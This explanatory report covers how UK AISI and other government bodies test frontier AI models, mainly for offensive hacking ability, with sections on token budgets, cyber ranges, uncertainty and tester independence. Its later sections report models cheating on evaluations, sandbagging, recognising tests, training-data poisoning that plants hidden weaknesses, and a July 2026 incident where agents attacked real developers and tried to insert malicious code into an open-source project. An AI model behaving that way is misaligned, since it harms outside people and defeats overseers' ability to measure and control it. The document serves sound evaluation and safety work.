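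Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, need more hardware if testers run them on their own machines. A small model fits on a single server with specialised chips, but the largest need far more. UK AISI's *Engineering Playbook*, a guide for other testing teams, includes "supercomputer-scale" hosting for them. Fine-tuning a model takes more memory than running it, because the computer must also calculate how to adjust the weights. Testers can pay for fine-tuning instead if the developer offers it through its interface.

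The best use for a supercomputer is research that trains new models from scratch. UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained models on Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful AI supercomputer, to find out how easily someone could sabotage a model through its training data. They could not have run this experiment on a developer's finished model. About 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden weakness, and larger models were about as vulnerable as smaller ones, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*.

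Most tests of closed frontier models therefore need a budget for model use and some rented servers, but no supercomputer.

### Why a small token budget understates a model

In a hacking test, the model works as an agent. It types a command, reads the result, decides what to do next, and repeats this until it succeeds or runs out of tokens. At each step it usually rereads much of its earlier work, and testers count those tokens too. An agent that takes 100 steps and reads 100,000 tokens at each one has used 10 million tokens.

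Suppose an agent attempts a task five times. One attempt succeeds after 1 million tokens, one after 4 million and one after 20 million, while the other two never succeed. A tester who stops every attempt at 2.5 million tokens reports a success rate of 20%. The same model scores 40% with a limit of 10 million tokens and 60% with a limit of 50 million.

The graph of these success rates is called a capability curve. If N is the number of attempts, its height at a budget of t tokens is:

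S(t) = (number of attempts that succeed within t tokens) / N

A single score measures a model's performance at one compute budget. If more compute would still raise the score, it is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

In March 2026, UK AISI and the AI security company Irregular published evidence that ordinary compute budgets had become too small for hacking tests. For UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private tasks. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular 1,000 turns. UK AISI also used a tool that helped the agents keep track of their earlier work, because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once.

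Agents solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones. The samples were large enough to show this trend but too small to measure success rates precisely. The researchers also could not fully separate the model's ability from the effect of the software around it.

Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In UK AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of 25 points from a 25-fold increase. If the trend continued, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

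UK AISI also tested seven models on two cyber ranges. For three of the models it has tested this way (Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Sonnet 4.5), it reports averages over 15 attempts with up to 10 million tokens and 5 attempts with up to 100 million. The models got further as the token budget grew. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the range called The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester with a 10-million limit would have concluded that none of them could finish it.

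A model's score can level off as compute increases either because the model has reached the limit of its ability or because it has little left to gain. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that three of five models were still improving noticeably on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. The oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, probably because it had reached the limit of its ability. The newest, Mythos Preview, had levelled off because it had already completed most of the attack.

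### Where extra compute helps little

McFadyen and colleagues, who mostly work at UK AISI, also ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside hacking. Each model attempted each task ten times. In five of those attempts, it learned whether each answer it submitted was right (or, for medical questions, how good it was) and could try again. In the other five, it could also revise its answer but learned only that the answer had been saved. The researchers then compared results at the highest compute limit they allowed with results at the limit other testers usually set.

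| Benchmark | Subject | Usual token limit | Highest limit tested | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FrontierMath** | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| **TerminalBench** | Tasks on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| **SWE-Bench Pro** | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
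| **HealthBench** | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Software tasks can need a lot of compute, even though the gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro were small. Testers already give models large budgets for these tasks, so the researchers less than doubled the limit, whereas they raised HealthBench's limit 625-fold. When UK AISI compared budgets of 1 million and 10 million tokens instead, performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25%.

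HealthBench is the only test on which longer work clearly did not help. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. This may be because a model either knows the medical facts or doesn't, but McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that the AI model grading the answers may have missed improvements. The FrontierMath result is also uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems.

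On HealthBench, the share of questions with a good answer did rise, from 50% to 78%, when the researchers divided the same total budget among ten short attempts and counted the best answer. But a patient asking for medical advice usually can't tell which of ten answers is best, and neither can a novice asking how to grow a pathogen.

Hacking is easier to check, because a computer shows fairly quickly whether an attack has worked. UK AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work. Written questions about biology or chemistry may therefore need much less compute than hacking tests, but this is a guess, because none of these benchmarks measured help with weapons.

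### Longer tasks need more tokens

UK AISI compared the fewest tokens that any tested agent needed to solve a task with the time a skilled human would take. The comparison covered 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. The result was roughly a power law:

N = a × h^b

Here N is the number of tokens, h is the hours a person takes to do the task, a is the number of tokens for a one-hour task, and b is the exponent, which sets how fast N grows with h. UK AISI estimates b at about 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 times as many tokens if b is 0.7, and twice as many if b is 1.0.

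The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and the smallest budget with which any model completed it was about 30 million tokens. With these numbers, the formula gives 1.5 million to 3.7 million tokens for a one-hour task, which fits UK AISI's statement that such tasks take millions of tokens. A similar attack that took a human 200 hours would then need 150 million to 300 million tokens. If a tester stopped every attempt at 100 million tokens, even a model with the skill to complete that attack would probably fail.

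The relation is only a rough guide. The same calculation predicts that an eight-hour hacking task needs at least 12 million tokens. But in UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's longest tasks, of about eight hours or more, on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. UK AISI's rule of thumb that week-long tasks take billions of tokens also looks too high for its own formula, which gives 360 million for a 40-hour week even at 9 million tokens an hour and an exponent of 1.0.

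Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why the cost of running AI agents is rising. Agents now do longer tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, and they may also cost more relative to what a person would charge for the same task. If only the first is happening, the higher cost doesn't make AI less cost-effective for an attacker compared with human labor.

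Token limits also affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. Testers often measure a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given probability, such as 80%, where length is how long the task takes a person. For the best models, UK AISI estimates an 80% time horizon of about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The higher figure may be an extrapolation, because the longest task in the institute's suite in May was 12 hours. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the time horizon doubled every 67 to 91 days with the lower limit and every 40 to 50 days with the higher one.

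UK AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit to track progress, although it acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. A fixed limit makes results comparable from year to year, and without it the newest models solve so many tasks that their time horizons cannot be calculated. These are good reasons to keep a low limit for measuring trends, but a model's failure on tasks at that limit is poor evidence that it is safe to release.

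### What it costs to test one model

UK AISI warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The basic calculation is simple:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × average cost per attempt

With a limit of 50 million tokens, UK AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and always less than $60. Its full suite has 96 short hacking tasks. Five attempts at each task would cost about 96 × 5 × $10 = $4,800.

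An attempt on a cyber range that uses 100 million tokens costs more, about $85 for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, according to UK AISI. Ten attempts on each of two ranges would therefore cost about $1,700. The hacking tests for one model come to about $6,500, excluding staff and servers. That estimate combines prices from different studies, and a newer model may cost more per token.

If the testers allowed ten times as many tokens, the bill would rise to at most $65,000, and probably less, because attempts stop using tokens once they succeed. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, which would raise the success rate by about 18 percentage points at the rate in UK AISI's example. The increase would matter most for tasks that the model had never solved, since even one success would change the conclusion.

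The minimal team would spend $78,000 a year on hacking tests for its 12 or so models, leaving most of its $0.6 million for compute to cover other tests and mistakes. With the tenfold budget, the hacking tests could cost $780,000, which is more than the team has for all its compute but less than 1% of UK AISI's yearly funding.

The total compute also includes runs that never appear in a published result. Testers run a new task many times before they trust it. They may also repeat the full suite with and without safeguards, or on a later version of the model, and each repeat uses as much compute as the first run. Retesting a later version can change the result. A newer copy of Mythos Preview completed a cyber range that the earlier one had failed to finish.

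Testers can save money by stopping when more attempts would add little information. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool that ends a set of attempts once the estimated success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it avoided between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts without affecting the scores. A hacking test with only five attempts per task leaves fewer attempts to cut. The tool also requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, since a single rare success may be what the tester is looking for.

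Irregular also suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a range attempt costs $85 and one in ten works, each success costs $850. A human expert at $100 an hour (an invented rate) would charge $2,000 for the same 20 hours of work. At these prices, the model is cheaper than the expert even though it succeeds only 10% of the time. The Last Ones has no defenders, though, and nine failed attempts on a real network might alert the people defending it.

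Prices can also fall quickly. UK AISI estimates that an attempt using 100 million tokens costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models from China. DeepSeek's model is much less capable on the ranges and doesn't yet complete an attack at that price. But a budget that seems extravagant for an attacker today may be ordinary in a year or two, so testers have reason to try such budgets early.

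### Access to public supercomputers

Isambard-AI opened in Bristol in July 2025 at a cost of £225 million. It has 5,448 specialised chips and ranked 11th among the world's supercomputers that November, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. It belongs to the AI Research Resource, a group of public machines that also includes Dawn in Cambridge.

Researchers normally have to compete for time on the machine, and every call for applications so far has attracted more demand than it could meet. In one call, the *AIRR compute opportunity*, Britain's research funding body, UKRI, offered each project between 50,000 and 1.4 million chip-hours. The upper figure is equivalent to using the whole machine for almost 11 days.

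UK AISI instead has priority access to computing resources that its *About* page values at more than £1.5 billion, including Britain's programme for a larger "exascale" supercomputer. That figure is the value of the machines, which UK AISI shares with many other users. The government page *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* puts public investment in Isambard-AI and Dawn at only about £350 million by 2030, so most of the £1.5 billion must be for other machines or future ones. Priority is still useful because a testing body might otherwise wait months for hardware to study a model that is already public.

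A tester with its own hardware is independent of developers only if it also has the model's weights. It can run an open-weight model for as long as it likes, without the developer seeing the test questions or changing the model partway through. But UK AISI could not have used Isambard-AI to get around the White House's request in September 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not share their models' weights.

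Even with an open-weight model, testers may depend on someone else to host it until the weights are released. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, days before the planned release of its weights. According to CAISI (2026), the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run, so they had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. This made the estimate less certain than for other models. They could also run The Last Ones, which Kimi K3 completed in one of ten attempts.

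UK AISI found that the best open-weight models in mid-2026 were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government that lost all access to closed models could still test open-weight ones to learn roughly what closed models could do about half a year before. UK AISI did not know whether open-weight models would match the large jumps in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that April, so this delay could grow.

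## Running a test and trusting its result

In April 2026 UK AISI published the results of its hacking tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Star, no other government organisation outside the United States had access to the model for safety testing. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives enough detail to follow one test from start to finish. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, explains much of the thinking behind such tests.

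### From a threat to a task

Testers first work out how the harm would happen: who wants to cause it, what stops them today, and which of those obstacles a model could remove. UK AISI calls this risk modelling. Without it, nobody can tell what a model's 80% on a coding test means for the safety of a power station. The Last Ones, the practice network in this example, simulates an attack by someone who already has access to a company's network and wants control of all of it.

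Testers can't attack a real company, so they need a stand-in, which *Declare and Justify* (2024) calls a proxy task. The paper argues that effective regulation depends on testers stating the assumptions that connect their tests to the real threat.

UK AISI gave Mythos Preview two kinds of proxy task. In the first, a "capture the flag" challenge, the model has to find text hidden in a target computer, and a program can check whether it found the right text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the hardest of four levels, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests one skill, while a real attack requires dozens of steps in the right order. The second task, The Last Ones, therefore has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it.

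This network is easier to attack than most real ones. The model starts inside the network and isn't penalized for setting off alarms, the designers left a route to the end, and nobody defends the machines. UK AISI states these limits, so readers can judge how far the result applies to a particular company.

A proxy can also mislead by simulating the wrong user. If the concern is what a beginner could do with a model, an expert's carefully worded questions will make the model look more helpful than a beginner would find it. UK AISI suggests taking the questions from recorded conversations between beginners and AI models. It also found that models' scores varied greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others.

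### The baseline and the model's best effort

To interpret a score, testers need something to compare it with. UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. To measure such a figure, testers have to decide how skilled the participants should be, how long they get, whether they can use the internet and what they earn for succeeding. If participants received a flat fee and gave up after an afternoon, for example, the model would look better than it should.

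Other models provide a second baseline. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps. For chemistry and biology, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how well models and PhD-level experts write laboratory protocols.

Testers then try to bring out the most the model can do. They can reword the instructions, change settings such as the randomness of its answers, fine-tune it, bypass its safeguards, or write software that lets it use tools and manage files. UK AISI explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack the network and allowed it 100 million tokens per attempt. The model was still making progress at that limit, so the result probably underestimates what it can do.

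This work can also produce an overestimate. If testers try 50 sets of instructions on the same ten tasks and report the best score, they may have found instructions that happen to suit those tasks. UK AISI uses separate tasks for practice and for the final test, as is standard in machine learning. Deciding how much effort to spend on each model is harder. Spending a week on adjustments for one model gives a better estimate of its limits, but makes it unfair to compare that model with one that got an afternoon.

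### Scores, transcripts and uncertainty

Models don't do the same thing every time, so UK AISI ran Mythos Preview through The Last Ones ten times. The model took over the whole network in 3 of the 10 attempts, becoming the first to finish the test. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts.

Mythos Preview's three complete attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 usually completed. Mythos Preview's main advantage was that it sometimes got past the point where both models tended to stop.

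Written answers are harder to score than a captured flag. UK AISI's experts write a list of what a good answer must contain, and another AI model grades the answers against that list. Human experts also grade some answers to calibrate the automatic grader.

Testers also need to check the transcript, the record of everything the model wrote and did. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came before the industrial equipment, so the test didn't show how well it could attack that equipment. Few people could read the millions of words an attempt can produce, so UK AISI has released Transect, a tool that lets a tester follow an agent's work, find the parts that need a closer look, and check an interpretation against the original text.

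With ten attempts, the uncertainty is large. The table adds 95% confidence intervals to published results on The Last Ones. The figures for Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, come from NIST. Those for a newer copy of Mythos Preview come from a UK AISI post quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

| Model | Attempts completed | 95% interval for the success rate | Average steps |
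|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | 16 |
| **Kimi K3** | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% | 17 |
| **Mythos Preview, April 2026** | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 22 |
| **Mythos Preview, May 2026** | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | Not given |

The rise from three completions to six could be due to chance, because two models that both succeeded 45% of the time would differ by at least three completions about a quarter of the time. The newer copy's 3 completions in 10 attempts on Cooling Tower are better evidence of improvement, because no model had finished that range before. A model that fails all ten attempts may still be able to succeed, since a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail all ten about 35% of the time.

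The intervals also reflect only uncertainty about how often a model would take over this particular network if UK AISI kept repeating the test. Ten more attempts would narrow the intervals, but testers would need to test on more networks to learn how the model would perform against a company whose network looks different.

UK AISI's conclusion stays within these limits. It found that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

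### Zero Energy and the short life of a hard test

By July 2026, four closed models and Kimi K3 had completed The Last Ones. UK AISI had predicted in April that networks without defences would soon stop distinguishing the best models from one another, and it began to build harder networks.

The hardest simulated network so far is Zero Energy, which represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. The models received a goal and administrative control of the research computers, but no hints.

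UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it finished, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

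*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts had spent five months building the range. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. UK AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

If two models always pass a test, evaluators can't rank them by success rate, but they can still compare time and cost. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. So UK AISI can still get some use out of the Zero Energy test while it builds a replacement.

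Twelve successes out of twelve make it very likely that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed against this network most of the time (the 95% interval for its success rate is 74% to 100%). The result is weaker evidence that it could do the same to real companies. Zorz lists UK AISI's caveats: the developers' safeguards were off, no security staff were watching, one important Windows protection was missing because it didn't work in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations rely on.

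UK AISI also made a mistake, a fault in the range's router that let the models reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The result therefore doesn't show that they could have got in from outside, although they still had to beat the defences of the machines they reached. It also doesn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Even with these caveats, if a range takes five months to build and the next models solve it at the first attempt, a testing body needs permanent staff dedicated to building new tests. A team that only runs existing tests on new models will end up reporting perfect scores that no longer distinguish one model from the next.

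### Biology, chemistry and safeguards

Software can confirm that an attack on a practice network has worked, but it can't safely check whether a novice has made a dangerous virus. For biology and chemistry, testers therefore use uplift studies with human volunteers, which are too slow to repeat for every new model.

UK AISI uses these studies to find out what level of ability is worrying, then watches for that level with cheaper automated tests. In an invented example, a model scoring 40% on a set of biology questions gives novices no measurable help, while one scoring 70% helps them a great deal. Testers could then look more closely at any later model that scores above 40%. The score is only a rough guide to how much a model helps novices, because two studies can't show where between 40% and 70% the help begins, and a later model might explain things better without knowing more biology.

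The methods are still unsettled. On 24 November 2026 CAISSI published a first public draft of guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and asked for comments by 22 February 2027. Common guidance would be especially useful for measuring uplift because uplift is a difference between two groups' results. If one team gives its control group a good search engine and a week, and another gives its control group a textbook and an afternoon, the same model will appear to provide more uplift in the second study.

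Safeguards tests measure how much effort an attacker needs, so the tester must decide what the attacker can do. In October 2026 UK AISI reported on biological models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. This worked well as a safeguard, but further training could sometimes undo it. That is a serious weakness for a model with public weights, since anyone can train it further, whereas a company that keeps its weights private can refuse to allow further training.

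In expert red teaming, UK AISI's specialists either follow a set scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, or give the model a broad goal and see how far it gets. They usually test each scenario only once, so they learn a lot about how a model helps but little about how often it does.

UK AISI's 2024 plan for fitting all this into a short period of access was to test in tiers:

1. Automated tests cover many areas in a few days, with one to two weeks for the whole process, including checks and a report.
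2. If those tests suggest a marked rise in a dangerous ability, staff spend one to two weeks adapting their methods to the model, devising new attacks and examining individual successes and failures.
3. If the concern remains or the jump is large, full expert red teaming follows, sometimes with an uplift study. This can take several weeks.

The first tier is the weak point, because if the automated tests miss a danger, nobody starts the more careful ones. The institute acknowledged that it did not know how often this would happen, but it had little choice about relying on automated tests. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a member of the institute explains that it chose to focus on them early partly because it had only a short period of access to models before release.

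### Shared tools and joint tests

Much of the difference between two testers' results can come from their software. A program that cuts off a model's answers or handles errors badly will lower the model's score. In April 2024 UK AISI published Inspect, the free framework it uses to write its own tests. Inspect sends the model its instructions, runs tools for it, manages long exchanges and grades the answers. Another team can use the same code and change only the model. UK AISI later added a collection of ready-made tests, software for isolating AI agents, and Inspect Scout, which searches transcripts.

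The Engineering Playbook of June 2026 made public parts of the computing system behind these tests. AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted UK AISI's tools, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Using shared tools saves a new institute months of work and makes results easier to compare, but a bug in Inspect could distort many testers' results in the same direction. Occasionally repeating tests with different software would help catch such a bug.

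Even with common software, testers must still make many choices, such as how many tokens to allow and what counts as a correct answer. The international network's July 2026 guidance covers these choices. It also advises testers to improve their elicitation in rounds and to keep logs that help them find faults.

Three members of the network also published their own advice, which the AI Security Institute summarises. France's institute recommends starting from the decision that a test will inform and asking which results would change it. This would spare a small team many tests that wouldn't affect the decision. Singapore's institute writes about testing whole systems, including their tools and users, instead of the model alone. Canada's institute advises evaluators to be as open as possible about their methods while withholding dangerous details and test data.

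Joint exercises show whether different teams can apply the same method. A network exercise that UK AISI reported in July 2025 tested agents for fraud, cyber attacks and leaks of sensitive information. The British and American institutes have tested several models together, including OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024 and Kimi K3 in 2026. When two teams share tasks and software, agreement between them shows that the result is repeatable, but both could be using tasks that represent the threat poorly.

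### What can make a result wrong

A model cheats when it completes a task without using the skill the testers want to measure, for instance by finding the answer in a file that someone forgot to delete. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. All five frontier models in the study cheated, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026).

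Cheating makes a model look more skilled than it is, and the transcript is the best place to find it. If a model solves 10 of 20 tasks and the transcripts show that it cheated on three, a careful tester reports 35% without the cheating and 50% with it. The true figure could lie anywhere between, since the model might have solved some of those three tasks honestly. Sometimes it is unclear what counts as cheating. Zero Energy had no intended route, so a model that exploited the faulty router was arguably acting as a real attacker would, but it was also exploiting a flaw in the test.

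Leaked answers also raise scores, because a model may have memorised them in training. Testers can keep questions private, as Canada's institute recommends for sensitive datasets, and can write new ones to check for leaks. If a model scores 80% on old questions and 55% on new ones of the same difficulty, some of the old ones were probably in its training data. But whenever a government tests a closed model, the questions pass through the developer's computers, so they are not completely secret.

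A test can also miss an ability because the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. For example, a model might answer chemistry questions wrongly because it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions. UK AISI has tried ten ways of detecting sandbagging in an "auditing game", in which investigators try to work out which models are hiding their abilities. Weak instructions or faulty tools can produce the same low score even when the model isn't sandbagging, so a tester who sees a surprising failure should first look for a mistake in the test.

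A model that recognises a test can distort the results in either direction. It may behave well because it expects someone to be watching, or do something harmful because it thinks the victims aren't real. Test environments reveal more than their designers expect. In April 2026 UK AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still named the institute, inferred an operator's identity and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

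Successes are much easier to interpret than failures. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that when a model honestly completes a task, it has shown that it can do at least that much. A false success can come from cheating or leaked answers, but not from sandbagging or weak elicitation. Testers can look for cheating and leaked answers by reading the transcripts and asking new questions. When a model fails, it may lack the ability, may be hiding it, or may have needed better tools or more tokens.

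Scores also support predictions about similar tasks. A model that correctly answers 60% of a random sample from a set of cybersecurity questions will probably get about 60% of the rest right. A prediction about real attacks needs further assumptions, and the tester has to defend each of them.

A government can be confident that a model has a dangerous ability, but much less confident that it lacks one. These tests are therefore better suited to detecting dangerous abilities than to clearing a model for release. To support a claim of safety, a tester would have to show that strong elicitation failed to bring out the ability, that the model tried, and that it also can't do harder versions of the task. Even then, the record of 2026 is a reason for caution, because the finding applies to one model and may not hold for its successor a few months later.

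### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine hacking test. The AI agents under test had acted against real people and organisations on the internet without being instructed to. UK AISI published its findings a week later in its *Incident Report*.

The test compared two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 with the other five models. These rates are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere. The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents used things that earlier ones had left online, and most of the actions belonged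 to one sustained effort.

A human maintainer stopped the most serious action, the attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project. Some of the other actions had limited effects outside the test. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

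Several of the causes were UK AISI's own decisions and errors. It had allowed internet access, had the filters switched off, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In a number of runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules, though some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

It is also unclear what the agents took to be real, and UK AISI calls its evidence on this mixed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one agent wrote in its reasoning that the website it was using was "genuinely real", yet the agent apparently concluded that the real developers it targeted were part of the exercise. If so, this is the reverse of the usual worry, which is that models will recognise when they are being tested.

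The institute stopped all related tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It informed GitHub, the website where most of the activity took place, contacted others affected, and planned an independent review by METR. It also paused its highest-risk cyber tests.

The pause lasted about two months. On 1 October, UK AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. It had first tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring of tests, and reviewed how it designs tests and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre helped, and some of the work was still unfinished.

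UK AISI presents the incident as the kind of discovery it exists to make, in a controlled test and before more capable models spread. That is partly fair. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported incidents of their own, so the behaviour was not peculiar to one laboratory, and UK AISI published its account within a week. But the test was less controlled than this description implies. The activity began on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed, and it was caught by general security monitoring because nobody had built a monitor for the test itself. The agents were also running in a configuration that the public couldn't buy, so the test exposed these people to a risk they would not otherwise have faced.

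A government tester can cause the harm it studies, because it collects the most capable models, removes their safeguards and instructs them to attack things. It therefore needs security at least as good as it would expect from a developer. UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA list ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They advise these organisations to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, to limit network access to an approved list where possible, and to prepare ways of shutting an agent down quickly. They also advise them to rehearse incidents, notify the government, and define what counts as a near miss.

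Evaluators can study some questions in simulation, which protects outsiders, but an agent may recognise the simulation as a test. In September 2026, UK AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attempt similar unsanctioned attacks in a simulated setting and found that it did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Limits on internet access also make hacking tests less realistic, because a real attacker can go online for tools and information. A model may therefore perform worse in a test than it would when helping a criminal. UK AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for a test instead of granting it by default, but it hopes that fine-grained controls will preserve most of the realism.

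## Keeping the tester independent and its findings public

UK AISI published its account of the July incident within a week, even though the incident embarrassed it. No law required it to publish, and ministers could probably have stopped it because the institute is part of a government department. That summer, Trump administration officials stopped the US government's testing centre from publishing some of its work.

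### Companies, politicians and secrecy

A tester that depends on companies for access has a reason to stay on good terms with them. If a harsh report meant getting the next model two days before launch rather than three weeks before, some testers would soften their wording even if no one threatened them. UK AISI's record is fairly reassuring, because it keeps reporting serious flaws and developers still send it new models. But outsiders can't see what testers leave out to keep a company friendly. Governments can cut off access too, as the White House did to UK AISI for at least 17 days in the autumn.

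An elected government should decide which risks its testers study, so some political direction is legitimate. When Lutnick remade the US AI Safety Institute in 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* said openly that he was acting under President Trump's direction. Voters can judge a change of priorities like that. Political direction becomes dangerous when officials can influence a test's result, for example by dismissing a director who reports unwelcome findings.

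Secrecy does harm even when the testers are honest, because nobody outside can catch their mistakes. Readers know to discount the Zero Energy result a little only because UK AISI disclosed the faulty router. Secrecy also makes selective publication possible. If a government body tests ten models, finds serious problems in five, and publishes only its reports on the other five, the public gets the wrong impression even though every published report is accurate.

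### The American centre in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him after four days, a move some attributed partly to its antipathy towards Anthropic. In Mitchell's milder account, the department chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still being onboarded. A government has good reason to check a director's ties to a former employer. But if officials reject someone because they dislike one company, the staff learn which findings officials would welcome.

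Fortune (2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May, including some of unreleased models. Transformer reports that in the same month the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

Trump signed the executive order on frontier models on 2 June. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story, which linked the pause to fears that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

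The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), doesn't require CAISI to stop publishing. It lets agencies share their classified assessments of cyber capabilities with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but doesn't mention sharing them with the public. It also doesn't mention classifying tests of biology or chemistry, so any secrecy about those tests needs a separate justification.

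Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. He supported the NSA's role but asked them to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He argued, on grounds of competition as much as safety, that public findings help American researchers and developers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned businesses about security flaws in its models.

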